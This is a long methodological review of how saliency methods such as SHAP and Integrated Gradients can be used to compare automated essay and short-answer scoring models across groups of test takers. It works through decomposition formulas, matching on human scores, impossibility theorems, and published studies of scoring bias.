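Judging a saliency map by its plausibility is risky in a study of bias. If a model that scores science answers deducts points for "leafs", a faithful map will highlight "leafs", and a teacher may dismiss the map because spelling has nothing to do with how trees cool a street. A map that highlighted "shade" and "cools" instead would look much more plausible but hide the deduction. Deletion tests don't rely on plausibility, but they run the model on texts that no student would write. A model trained only on whole essays may give almost any score to three isolated words.

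## What a difference in saliency between two groups can mean

An auditor with saliency values for thousands of responses will usually average them by group. These averages can differ even if the model deducts the same amount for the same mistake, because one group may make the mistake more often. Suppose misspelling contributes −0.12 points to the average second-language writer's score and −0.03 points to the average native speaker's. A model that deducts 0.30 points from anyone who misspells a word would produce these averages if 40 percent of the second-language writers and 10 percent of the native speakers misspelled a word.

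### Total saliency repeats the score gap

Under completeness, the saliency values of a response add up to its score minus the baseline's score. If the baseline score is the same number c for every response, averaging over a group gives

mean total saliency = mean score − c

Subtracting group B's average from group A's removes c:

mean total saliency of A − mean total saliency of B = mean score of A − mean score of B

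For example, if the model gives native speakers an average score of 3.4, second-language writers 2.9 and the baseline 0.5, the groups' mean total saliencies are 2.9 and 2.4. The gap is 0.5 points in both scores and total saliency, so comparing total saliency adds nothing to comparing scores. This also holds among responses with the same human score, where the gap in total saliency equals the gap in model scores.

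Saliency is more useful for dividing the gap among features. The 0.5-point gap might consist of 0.2 points from spelling, 0.2 from grammar and 0.1 from vocabulary. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial that accompanies the SHAP software, uses the same identity to break down differences between men's and women's predicted credit risk.

The identity fails if the baseline score varies between responses. Some analysts use a baseline of padding tokens as long as the response, and a model may score long padding differently from short padding. Suppose it gives 1.0 to 150 padding tokens and 1.3 to 300. If group A writes 150 tokens, group B writes 300, and both average a score of 3, their mean total saliency is 2.0 and 1.7, a difference of 0.3 points despite equal average scores. Using one baseline of fixed length for everyone avoids this. Dropping the special tokens or summing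 absolute values also breaks the identity.

### Whether the gap is deserved

The tutorial simulates 10,000 loan applicants, with women and men equally likely to default. In one version, women's reported income is too low by a random amount of up to $30,000. The model rates women as riskier, and the SHAP values correctly trace the gap to reported income. But the values can't distinguish this measurement error from a real difference in income because, as the tutorial points out, they would also single out income if women really earned less.

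The same ambiguity affects essay scores. If spelling accounts for 0.2 points of the gap between two groups, saliency attributes 0.2 points to spelling whether the test measures language or science.

Saliency methods can also attribute a gap to a feature when the fault is in the training labels. In another version of the simulation, the records omit some of the women's defaults. This creates no gap while the model's four inputs are all unrelated to sex. When the simulation adds a shopping score that is correlated with sex, the model uses it to reproduce the error, and SHAP assigns the resulting gap to shopping. Similarly, if a scoring model has learned from prejudiced raters to deduct points for "temperatur", the saliency falls on the spelling, although the fault is in the ratings.

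The tutorial separates the two kinds of error by adding sex to the model's inputs. The gap caused by the faulty records then moves from the shopping score to sex, while a gap caused by faulty job histories stays where it was. A test maker could try this with an experimental copy of a scoring model. But the result would be harder to interpret than in the simulation, because a group label could also pick up real differences in skill that the other features miss.

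Saliency has a clear advantage over comparing average predictions when two biases cancel. In one simulated case, faulty default records favour women and faulty job histories hurt them. The average predictions show no measurable gap, but the saliency breakdown shows both effects. A woman who never shopped at the favoured store doesn't benefit from the faulty default records, so she still gets a worse rating than she should. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) makes the general point that positive and negative differences between groups in individual features can add up to zero.

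### Prevalence and weight

A feature's share of the gap depends on how common it is in each group and on its average saliency where it occurs. Let pA and pB be the proportions of responses that contain the feature, and wA and wB its average saliency in those responses. The feature contributes pA × wA to group A's average score and pB × wB to group B's. The difference splits exactly into two parts:

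pA wA − pB wB = (pA − pB) × (wA + wB)/2 + (wA − wB) × (pA + pB)/2

The first term is the prevalence part, and the second is the weight part. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, trace this formula to the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa, who published it in 1955. Demographers had been asking how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from their age distributions. For saliency, misspelling corresponds to an age group, and the points deducted for it correspond to that age group's death rate.

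The table applies the formula to three invented cases, where A is the second-language group.

| Case | Prevalence in A and B | Weight in A and B | Prevalence part | Weight part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight | 40% and 10% | −0.30 and −0.30 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Same prevalence | 25% and 25% | −0.40 and −0.20 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Both differ | 40% and 10% | −0.40 and −0.20 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.14 |

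In the first case, described at the start of this section, the model deducts the same amount from everyone for a misspelling, and the entire gap comes from one group misspelling more often. In the second case, both groups misspell equally often, but the model deducts twice as much from group A for each misspelling.

The split in the third case depends on a convention. The formula multiplies the difference in prevalence by the average of the two groups' weights, but it could use either group's weight instead. With A's weight, the prevalence part is −0.12 and the weight part is −0.02. With B's weight, they are −0.06 and −0.08. The weight part therefore makes up 14 to 57 percent of the same gap. Kitagawa also gave a three-part version, which here assigns −0.06 to prevalence, −0.02 to weight and −0.06 to their interaction. An auditor should choose the version before seeing the results, or report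 several.

Economists use a closely related method to analyze wage gaps between groups. In his 1973 paper, Oaxaca interpreted the part of the gap due to differing coefficients, which corresponds to the weight part here, as a measure of discrimination. It is risky to interpret the weight part of a saliency difference the same way.

### How a model without group labels produces a weight difference

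A scorer might deduct 0.2 points for a misspelling and another 0.4 if the response also contains a grammar error, but nothing for a grammar error alone. A response with both errors loses 0.6 points, which Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both divide into −0.4 for the misspelling and −0.2 for the grammar error. If every misspelled response in group A also contains a grammar error, and none in group B does, the average saliency of a misspelling is −0.40 in A and −0.20 in B, as in the second case of the table. Yet the scorer applies the same rule to everyone, and a native speaker who made both errors would also lose 0.6 points.

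A weight difference can even make a model seem harsher on one group when it penalizes both equally. Suppose a model deducts one point from any response with misspellings, however many there are. Writers in group A make five misspellings and writers in group B make one. Shapley values assign −0.2 to each of A's misspellings and −1.0 to B's, so the model seems five times as harsh on B. If we use the average number of misspellings in place of prevalence, the prevalence part is 4 × (−0.6) = −2.4 and the weight part is 0.8 × 3 = +2.4. The two parts cancel because both groups lose one point.

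A weight difference could also mean that the model has learned to recognize second-language writers and penalizes them more. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, note that software can identify people's native languages from their written or spoken responses. The saliency values would look the same whether the model had learned a general rule about combined errors or a specific bias against second-language writers. Telling these two explanations apart requires changing the text, for example by adding the same misspelling to otherwise similar essays from both groups.

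### Unfair penalties with equal saliency

A model with equal weights for both groups can still be unfair. The penalty in the first case of the table is the same for everyone, but it is unfair on a science test. An auditor who looked only for weight differences would miss it.

A model's scores can differ between groups even when the group label has no saliency. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) treats a negligible SHAP value for the protected attribute as equivalent to demographic parity, which requires the model's outputs to have the same distribution in every group. The equivalence holds for a linear model with independent features, but *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) shows that it fails when features depend on each other. In the paper's example, a feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the group label is the feature's square,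 so it is 1 or 4. The model outputs the feature and ignores the label. The label's SHAP value is 0 under either rule for filling in missing features, but the model outputs −1 or 1 for one group and −2 or 2 for the other.

For a scoring model the test is even less informative, since a label that isn't among the inputs can't have any saliency.

### Comparing more than averages

Mougan and colleagues propose comparing the whole distribution of saliency values between groups. They say a model gives equal treatment if its saliency values, taken together, contain no information about group membership. To test this, they train a second model, the inspector, to predict a person's group from the saliency values. They measure its success by the AUC, the probability that it correctly identifies which person is from which group when given one from each. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

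Equal treatment, meaning that the saliency values have the same distribution in both groups, implies that the model's outputs do too, because the saliency values determine the output. The converse is false, since two groups can have the same distribution of scores for different reasons. For example, one group might gain points for vocabulary and lose them for grammar while the other does the opposite.

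The inspector has to use the features jointly. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example with two features, each present half the time, where the output is the first minus the second. People in one group have both features or neither, so their output is always 0, while people in the other have exactly one, so theirs is 1 or −1. Each feature's saliency alone has the same distribution in both groups, and the average outputs are equal, but the groups get very different results.

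The inspector is also unaffected by differences in the data that the model doesn't use. In one of Mougan and colleagues' simulations, a feature was correlated with group membership but unrelated to the outcome. Inspectors trained on the input data gave false positives, while the one trained on saliency values stayed near 0.5, the chance level. For a scoring model, the saliency-based inspector would therefore not indicate bias just because two groups write differently.

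All their experiments used tabular data, though, and their standard is too strict for testing a skill that differs between groups. If one group really has weaker grammar, its responses should have more negative saliency for grammar, so a useful comparison has to allow for differences in skill.

### Designing a comparison

Test makers have long handled differences in skill by matching. Differential item functioning is a method for finding questions on which a group does unusually well or badly given its performance on the rest of the test. Dorans and Schmitt (1991), in *Constructed Response and Differential Item Functioning*, say that it needs a rule for scoring answers and a variable for matching people. Zhang, Dorans and colleagues (2017), in *Differential Feature Functioning in Automated Essay Scoring*, took the idea from questions to the features of an essay-scoring system. For saliency,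 the equivalent is

matched difference = Σ q(r) × [mean saliency in A at score r − mean saliency in B at score r]

where r runs over the human scores and q(r) is a set of proportions that add up to 1 and are the same for both groups.

Loukina and colleagues used human scores from a real test of spoken English to show why matching matters. They selected 26,710 responses from speakers of six languages, then simulated a scorer by adding random noise to the human scores and fitting a regression. The scorer used no information about the speakers' languages, and its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. Yet it scored German speakers 0.13 standard deviations too low and Japanese speakers 0.11 too high, both beyond the 0.10 limit for subgroups. This happened because a noisy scorer pulls predictions towards the middle. German speakers averaged 3.35 on the four-point scale, so the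 pull lowered their scores, while Japanese speakers averaged 2.29, so it raised theirs. In a sample of 2,700 responses with the same mix of human scores for every language, all the differences fell below 0.02. By the identity above, the total saliency of an unmatched sample would contain the same false signal.

Even when two groups are matched on a single human score, they can differ in true skill because that score contains error. Two raters' scores on this test correlated at only 0.66. If that is the reliability of a rating within each language group, a German speaker with a 3 probably deserves a little more, since the German group averages 3.35, and a Japanese speaker with a 3 probably deserves less, since the Japanese group averages 2.29. The expected difference in true skill is (3.35 − 2.29) × (1 − 0.66) = 0.36 points. An unbiased model that scored true skill perfectly would therefore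 show a gap of 0.36 points between matched speakers. Averaging several ratings, or matching on the other questions of the test, would reduce this error but would not remove a prejudice that the raters share.

A difference in saliency between groups can also come from the questions they answered or the length of their responses. Loukina and colleagues sampled a similar number of people per language from each version of the test, because a testing company may use different versions in different countries, and an effect of the question could then look like an effect of language. Length matters most when analysts average saliency per token. If two responses each score 2 points above the baseline but one has 100 tokens and the other 200, the averages are 0.02 and 0.01. Comparing the total for each feature avoids this problem. Matching responses on length is more debatable, because if a model gives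 longer responses higher scores and one group writes less, matching hides that effect. It's best to report results with and without matching.

An auditor should also choose the features before looking at the saliency values. Testing 500 words at the usual 5 percent level would produce about 25 false findings even if the groups didn't differ. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent by the number of tests, which gives a level of 0.01 percent for 500 words and a less strict 0.5 percent for ten planned features. If the features come from an exploratory search, the auditor should test them again on a separate set of responses.

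A feature's weight is particularly uncertain in a small group, because it is calculated only from responses that contain the feature. In a group of 60 responses, the weight of a feature with a prevalence of 25 percent is calculated from 15 responses. If saliency varies between those responses with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.11 points in either direction, so a weight difference of 0.10 could easily be chance. Responses by the same person may also resemble each other. Loukina and colleagues found no such clustering in their data but warn that other data may need models that allow for it. Retraining adds more uncertainty because it may change the saliency values. Mougan and colleagues included this uncertainty by repeating their analysis 30 times, each time with a new split of the data and a retrained model.

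The Shapley calculation can include the matching directly. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) defines Shapley values that add up to the difference in average output between two groups whose members share chosen characteristics. If the chosen characteristic is the human score, these values would divide the gap in model scores between the matched groups among the input features.

### Using explanation differences to measure fairness

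Some researchers go further and treat a difference in explanations as a warning sign or as a kind of unfairness in its own right. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, take the first view. They define the average feature importance disparity of a subgroup as

| mean saliency of the feature in the subgroup − mean saliency of the feature in the whole dataset |

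Their motivation is an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Suppose teachers steer bright students in the majority towards finance and bright students in a minority towards maths. A model that selects students who study finance will find most of the bright students but miss those in the minority, because the same feature carries different information in the two groups.

Checking every possible subgroup is infeasible, so Chang and colleagues developed an algorithm that searches combinations of protected characteristics for the largest disparity in saliency. They tested it on four tabular datasets and measured the disparities on held-out records. One dataset, COMPAS, records whether criminal defendants reoffended within two years. In this dataset, the number of prior offences had much higher saliency for a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men, about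 9 percent of the training data. The model was about 1 percent less accurate for this subgroup and had a false positive rate about 1 percent higher. A separate model for the subgroup raised accuracy by 7 percent and cut the false positive rate by 7.5 percent. In this case the saliency disparity pointed to a subgroup for which the shared model worked poorly, although the ordinary fairness measures barely showed it.

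The measure is better for choosing what to investigate than for deciding whether a model is unfair. It compares averages over everyone in the subgroup, so it mixes prevalence and weight. With two equally large groups, it gives 0.045 for the first case in the table and 0.025 for the second, and neither number shows which kind of difference caused it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation between the feature and the protected characteristics can produce the disparity, and that a large value doesn't prove unfairness. In their results, subgroups with large disparities often had unusual error rates, but not always worse ones. They also note that the method needs protected characteristics defined in advance, which is harder for text.

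Popoola and Sheppard take the second view and regard consistent explanations as part of fairness. They penalize the model during training for any change in a prediction's explanation when the baseline switches from one group's average to the other's. The penalty reduced their measure of disparity on all four datasets they tried, for example from 0.190 to 0.066 on German credit records and from 0.193 to 0.034 on COMPAS. Predictive performance changed little.

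Popoola and Sheppard's measure was only weakly related to equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. Across 140 trained models the correlation was 0.244, and it was close to zero on a dataset of adult incomes. They conclude that explanations capture a separate dimension of fairness. We would also expect a weak correlation if the measure had little to do with fairness, so this result doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

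Applying the measure to a linear scorer suggests a reason for doubt. Integrated Gradients gives each feature its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline's value. Changing the baseline from group A's average to group B's changes the explanation by the weight times the difference between the two averages, whoever is being scored. Before Popoola and Sheppard rescale the values, a linear scorer therefore has a disparity whenever it uses a feature whose average differs between the groups. Among essays with a human score of 3, second-language writers might make more grammar errors and organize their arguments better. A language test that properly rewards both skills would fail this standard, and a penalty on the disparity could push the model to ignore part of what the test is meant to measure.

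### The impossibility theorems

Even a well-designed comparison relies on individual saliency values, and an auditor usually wants to use them to predict something, such as whether the score would change if the writer fixed the spelling. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of methods can't answer such questions reliably without further assumptions about the model.

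Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, then a feature's saliency depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorems also make two assumptions:

- The feature can vary within some range around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that range.
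- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the response with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

In an invented example, three scorers look only at the number of misspellings in an essay. The essay has four, and the baseline has none.

| Misspellings | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
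| 3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 4 (the essay) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Saliency of misspelling | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the saliency to equal the essay's score minus the baseline's. Misspelling has the same saliency under scorers 1 and 2, but correcting one misspelling raises the score by 0.2 under scorer 1 and lowers it by 0.2 under scorer 2. Scorers 1 and 3 behave identically around the essay, but misspelling has a saliency of 0 under scorer 3. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, for any behaviour near the response and any saliency value, some model has both.

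Therefore, no rule based on these values alone can beat guessing across all such models. If a rule guarantees at least an 80 percent chance of flagging any model that responds to a feature, it can't guarantee more than a 20 percent chance of clearing a model that doesn't. Flagging 80 percent of models at random, without using the saliency, would do just as well. The theorem is consistent with the identity for score gaps. The values still add up correctly, but they don't determine what happens when the response changes.

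This is a worst-case result, and sensible scoring models may not resemble scorer 2, but Bilodeau and colleagues also studied less extreme cases. For a simple family of curves with one randomly chosen coefficient, they proved that the sign of the saliency is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether saliency methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

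None of these experiments used text. The theorems apply naturally to quantities such as length, the number of errors or the entries of an embedding. They fit individual words less well, because a word is either present or absent and there are no intermediate values over which the score could rise and fall. If the model adds up the effects of the words in a text, a word's saliency against a baseline without it equals the change in score from deleting it. This no longer holds when words interact, as with the redundant mentions of shade and evaporation in the science question.

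The theorems leave several options open. All of the methods Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. The most general option is to change the input and run the model again. If the output can't change faster than a rate L, and one wants to know whether varying a feature by up to δ ever changes it by ε or more, then n random trials detect such an effect with probability

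1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give a 92 percent chance. The cost rises exponentially when several features vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 trials for ten features. For essays, choosing a few features in advance keeps the number manageable. Five kinds of error, each either left in or corrected, make only 32 versions of an essay.

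## What saliency maps of scoring models have shown

A search found no study with everything needed to compare saliency between groups of test takers: a scoring model, saliency values for real responses and information about who wrote them. Such a study may exist, because the search did not cover the October 2026 proceedings of AIME-Con, a conference on AI in educational measurement, or the full July 2026 proceedings of BEA, a workshop on language technology in education. It also covered reports from ETS, Cambium, Pearson and NBME only thinly. No such comparison appears in the descriptions of seven sessions on automated scoring or AI fairness in NCME's *Moving Measurement Forward* (2026), the programme of a large annual meeting of testing researchers.

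The published studies examine what scoring models rely on across all test takers. They are still useful for planning a group comparison, because several of the effects they report could create or hide a difference in saliency between groups.

### Essay scorers that depend on a few words

Early work on essay scoring used Integrated Gradients. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020) applied it to SkipFlow and MANN, two neural scorers designed before BERT, using ASAP, a public collection of school essays with human scores.

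In SkipFlow, almost all the saliency fell on the first 30 percent of an essay, and the paper concludes that the model scored essays on their first three or four lines. In MANN, the saliency was spread over the whole essay.

Essay B, the second-language essay about city trees, shows why this matters for a study of bias. It has 47 words, so the first 30 percent is 14 words. Only one of its five errors, "temperatur", falls in that part. A model like SkipFlow would give the other four almost no saliency, and an auditor who averaged over all five would conclude that errors hardly affect the score. But a writer who made all five errors in the opening lines might get a much lower score. The model would also disadvantage any group whose writers tend to put their main point at the end, and counting misspellings or grammar errors would not explain the gap in scores. Adding up the saliency in each tenth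 of the essay would show that the model relies mostly on the opening.

The 2020 paper also found that a word's saliency usually kept the same sign throughout an essay, but that the sign could change between essays of different lengths. This alone can create a difference between groups. Suppose a word's saliency is +0.05 in long essays and −0.05 in short ones. If 70 percent of the essays containing the word are long in group A, but only 30 percent are in group B, its average saliency is +0.02 in A and −0.02 in B. The word seems to help one group and hurt the other, although the model treats both groups the same at any given essay length.

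These papers are more convincing than a collection of maps because they also include tests in which essays were changed and scored again. In the 2020 study, removing the text around a few important words had little effect on the score, and adding false statements such as "the world is flat" raised it. In 2021, Singla and colleagues extended the work to a scorer built on BERT and found the same reliance on a few words. Adding a few words that often occur in essays with a particular score changed the model's score for about 95 percent of the essays.

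A model like this could be unfair to a group that writes equally good essays with different vocabulary. Neither study tested this, and the models they examined are now several years old. Newer scorers still have some of these weaknesses. Lingchen Kong and Jinnie Shin tested five transformer scorers in a study listed in NCME's programme. Some were still prone to giving inflated scores, and another was easily thrown off by typos.

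### Keywords and ideas in short answers

The main concern with scoring short answers is that a model may reward the right words instead of the right ideas. *An Empirical Investigation of Neural Methods for Content Scoring of Science Explanations* (Riordan et al., 2020) compared several kinds of model on middle school students' answers. Saliency maps showed that different models could give the same score for different reasons, and that they responded more to keywords than to complete ideas. The pretrained transformers seemed to depend less on accidental patterns in the training data than the other neural models did.

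Two scoring models that agree equally well with human raters, as measured by QWK, may treat a group differently. A test maker that replaces its model therefore can't assume that an earlier bias check still applies.

Saliency maps can also miss points that students lose because a model relies on keywords. Suppose a science question gives one point for explaining evaporation, and a student writes that "the water goes into the air and this makes the street cooler". The idea is right, but a model that relies on the word "evaporation" gives the answer a 0. If the empty baseline also scores 0, the saliency values add up to 0, and the map cannot assign the lost point to any word in the answer. If second-language writers paraphrase technical terms more often, they will lose more points this way, but a comparison of the words they did write may not reveal it.

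Using the average response as the baseline makes the loss visible. If half of all test takers use the keyword and the model adds one point for it, using the keyword contributes +0.5 and leaving it out contributes −0.5. This works only if the auditor treats "uses the keyword" as a feature of the response. It also requires human scores for the idea itself, to separate students who paraphrased it from students who didn't know it.

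Other early studies compared the words that matter to a model with the words that matter to people. In *Do Deep Neural Nets Display Human-like Attention in Short Answer Scoring?*, Zeng and colleagues (2022) had human graders mark the important words in students' answers, then compared these with the words given the largest attention weights. The two sets overlapped to some degree, whether or not the model and the graders agreed about the quality of the answer.

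The overlap is therefore a poor sign that a score is right. A grader and a model can both pick out "shade" and "water" and still score the answer differently. Since Zeng and colleagues used attention weights, their result doesn't show how much each word changed the score. They also ran a randomized experiment, which suggested that highlighting high-attention words could help human graders, but they said that how graders use the highlights needs more study.

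Törnqvist and colleagues presented ExASAG at BEA 2023. It turns the SHAP or Integrated Gradients values behind a pass or fail into a written explanation. They measured how well the method's selections agreed with the words people marked by intersection over union, the number of words that both the person and the method selected divided by the number that either selected. If a person marks ten words and the method selects eight, with four in common, the result is 4/14, or 0.29.

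A written explanation is easier for a student to read than a coloured map, but it can only be as faithful as the saliency values behind it. It may also leave out small deductions. For example, a sentence giving the strongest reason for a fail would probably not mention five misspellings that each lowered the score by 0.04 points.

### Features of school writing

The recent work closest to real testing practice comes from Pearson and the University of Iowa. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) analyzed about 12,700 responses to each of three writing prompts from grades 6 and 8. They scored two traits, Expression and Conventions, using separate models built on the encoder DeBERTa.

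The "fidelity-first" approach applied SHAP to surrogates, which are simpler models that try to reproduce the DeBERTa scores from measurable features of a response. It did not compute saliency for individual words. The name refers to checking how well the surrogates reproduced the scores before interpreting any features.

The two traits shared 15 to 18 of their 20 most important features (75 to 90 percent). Two lists of 20 chosen at random from 100 features would share only four on average. This overlap is a concern because the two scores are supposed to measure different things, like the Ideas and Conventions scores in Texas.

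There are several possible reasons for the overlap:

- Students who express themselves well may also make fewer errors, so the same features would predict both traits.
- Human raters may let errors influence their Expression scores, and the models may have learned this halo effect from them.
- General features such as length may predict almost any writing score.

The rankings can't distinguish between these explanations. A feature can also appear in both lists with very different weights or even opposite signs. Correcting the spelling in a sample of essays and scoring them again would show directly whether the Expression model deducts points for misspellings.

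Surrogates would make a group comparison easier, because named features are simpler to compare than thousands of words. But SHAP then explains the surrogate's score, and the surrogate doesn't reproduce the scoring model perfectly. For each response,

model score = surrogate score + remainder

so, with one baseline for everyone, the gap between two groups is

gap in model scores = gap in total SHAP values + gap in average remainders

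Suppose native speakers score 0.50 points higher on average than second-language writers, and the SHAP values account for 0.38 points of that gap. The other 0.12 points come from something the surrogate's features don't capture, perhaps a penalty for unusual word choice.

A surrogate could reproduce 95 percent of the variance in scores and still miss a penalty that falls entirely on one group. If second-language writers are a tenth of the test takers, a difference of 0.12 points between their average remainder and everyone else's accounts for a variance of only 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.12² = 0.0013. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the scores have a variance of 0.64, so the missed penalty accounts for about 0.2 percent of the total. An auditor should therefore report the average remainder for each group alongside the SHAP values. Hemenway and Wolfe distinguish this kind of evidence about a model's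 behaviour from a direct explanation of its internals.

### Explaining scores by sentence

Another recent approach explains scores sentence by sentence. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) applied it to models that rated transcripts of school lessons rather than student responses. The models scored the quality of teachers' feedback on a standard classroom observation rubric. The study computed Shapley values for each sentence and compared them with reasons written by large language models.

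In deletion tests, the Shapley values were more faithful than the written reasons. The sentences that influenced one model's scores also tended to influence other models' scores. Two models can rely on the same sentence but respond to different words in it, so this does not necessarily contradict Riordan and colleagues' finding that models reach the same score for different reasons. The tasks also differ, since a classroom transcript is much longer than a short science answer.

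Shapley values take much less computation when each unit is a whole sentence. Essay B has only three sentences, which form eight subsets, so a program can score them all. An essay with 20 sentences has about a million subsets, so a program still has to sample them.

The disadvantage for a study of bias is that a sentence's value combines the effects of its content and its language. The second sentence of essay B mentions shade and evaporation, but it also contains the errors "leafs" and "evaporate". If a science scorer adds 1.2 points for the ideas and deducts 0.4 for the errors, the sentence gets +0.8. The map would correctly show that the sentence helped the writer, but it would hide the unfair deduction. To find it, the auditor would need values for individual words or a second version with the errors corrected.

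*Through the Sentence Lens* (Mora Melanchthon, Keller and Horbach, 2026) also works with smaller parts of an essay, but explains the essay's score through fine-grained predictions. These predictions measure something different from saliency. For example, a sentence can be well written but add nothing to the total score because an earlier sentence already made the same point.

Kim and colleagues' system, AnalyticScore, converts each response into features that people can understand before scoring it, so the scores don't have to be explained after the fact. Its coding of these features agrees well with that of human annotators. An auditor could compare groups by calculating how common each feature is in each group and how much it adds to the score. But the coding itself could be biased. If the system fails to code a correct idea because the sentence is ungrammatical, it will score the response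 as if the idea were missing. To check for this, an auditor would need to compare the system's coding with human coding separately for each group.

### The nearest comparisons between groups

Researchers have also compared explanations between groups for models that don't score written responses. At the 2026 NCME meeting, Preston Botter and Ève Ryan presented a study of models that predict when English learners in Alaska will be reclassified as proficient, a topic close to educational fairness. They applied SHAP to random forests, which combine many decision trees, and looked at differences between Indigenous and non-Indigenous students.

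The most similar design comes from a medical study, *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026), which compares saliency maps of retinal images between demographic groups, for models that detect eye disease caused by diabetes. It averages the maps in each group and measures how similar the averages are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the disease looks different at different stages, it also compares the groups among patients with the same disease grade, which is equivalent to comparing essays with the same human score. The study uses two saliency methods, one based on gradients and one not, to check that the result doesn't depend on the method.

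Retinal images share a common layout, so averaging them position by position makes sense. This method doesn't transfer directly to essays, because the tenth word of one essay doesn't correspond to the tenth word of another. An essay study would have to average over features, such as spelling, grammar and content.

The measure of similarity would also need to change. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of proportions. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose language errors account for 20 percent of the saliency in one group and 40 percent in another, split equally between spelling and grammar, and content accounts for the rest. The divergence is only 0.035, even though the share for errors is twice as large in the second group.

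Proportions also leave out the size and sign of the effects. Suppose a model adds 0.6 points for content and deducts 0.2 for errors in group A, and adds 1.2 and deducts 0.4 in group B. In both groups, content accounts for 75 percent of the absolute saliency and errors for 25 percent, so the divergence is 0. For test scores, comparing the average points added or deducted for each feature is better.

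*Beyond the Score*, presented at an education conference in April 2026, examined how ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V2 scored 652 writing samples by adolescents, with and without demographic information about the writer. Adding this information changed both the scores and the reasons the models gave, which often put more emphasis on formal structure and less on emotional depth or cultural expression.

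The text was the same in both conditions, so differences in how the groups write can't explain the change. The study therefore comes closest to testing whether a scoring model treats the same feature differently depending on the writer's group. But it analyzed written reasons, which may not reflect what determined the score. *From Scoring to Explanations* found that such reasons had only a limited and inconsistent influence on the score. A natural next step would be to compute saliency for the same 652 samples in both conditions.

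*Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) trained a scoring model on essays with demographic labels added, and found inflated scores for several disadvantaged groups. It attributes the inflation to the model's attention layers, but its evidence is the average score change for each group. Since the label is part of the input, a saliency method could measure its effect on each essay's score. The result would apply only to models that receive demographic information, which scoring models normally don't.

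Test makers probably have enough responses for a proper comparison. Suppose a test maker has 12,700 responses to a prompt, as Hemenway and Wolfe did, and sets aside a fifth of them for the analysis. If a tenth of the writers are second-language writers, and 25 percent of them and 10 percent of the others misspell a word, the analysis has about 64 responses with a misspelling from second-language writers and 229 from the others. If the saliency of misspelling has a standard deviation of 0.2 points in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the groups is about ±0.06 points. That is precise enough to detect a model that deducts 0.1 points more from one group for the same mistake. The test maker would also need to know each writer's language background.

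## Score gaps between groups, and group information inside scoring models

Researchers have compared scores between groups far more often than they have compared saliency, partly because several large essay collections include demographic information about the writers. PERSUADE contains more than 25,000 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, with labels for gender, race, income, disability and English-learner status. TOEFL11 contains 12,100 essays from an English test, labelled by first language. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* uses ASAP 2.0, a public collection of about 24,000 essays with labels similar to PERSUADE's.

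### Gaps on American school essays

Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity*, fine-tuned XLNet, an encoder that can read longer texts than BERT, to score essays from PERSUADE, which has 25,488 essays on 15 questions. They tested the model on 10,356 essays it had not seen. The model's overall QWK with the human scores was 0.864, compared with 0.745 between two human raters.

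Matched score gaps were measured by weighting the essays so that both groups in each comparison had the same mix of human scores. The model scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than matched boys, and Black students 0.07 standard deviations lower than matched White students. Only these two gaps remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

These gaps are small. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, a gap of 0.07 is equivalent to one Black student in 14 scoring a point lower than a matched White student, while the rest score the same as their matches. Kwako and Ormerod point out that a gap this size still affects many students on a large test and could decide whether some of them graduate.

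The estimates for low-income students and English learners were larger, at −0.10 each, but less certain. For English learners, the gap was negative on all eleven questions that had a full set of labels and averaged −0.21 across them, about twice the overall figure. One possible reason is that English learners were concentrated on a few questions, while the model scored some questions too high and others too low, so combining the questions could hide part of the gap.

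### How much of the gap rating error could explain

Girls, White students and native speakers also got higher average scores from the human raters. Kwako and Ormerod therefore describe the model as magnifying existing differences. But error in the human scores can produce the same pattern with an unbiased model, as in the earlier example of German and Japanese speakers. A model that scored true skill perfectly would show a matched gap of

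difference in average human score × (1 − reliability of the human score)

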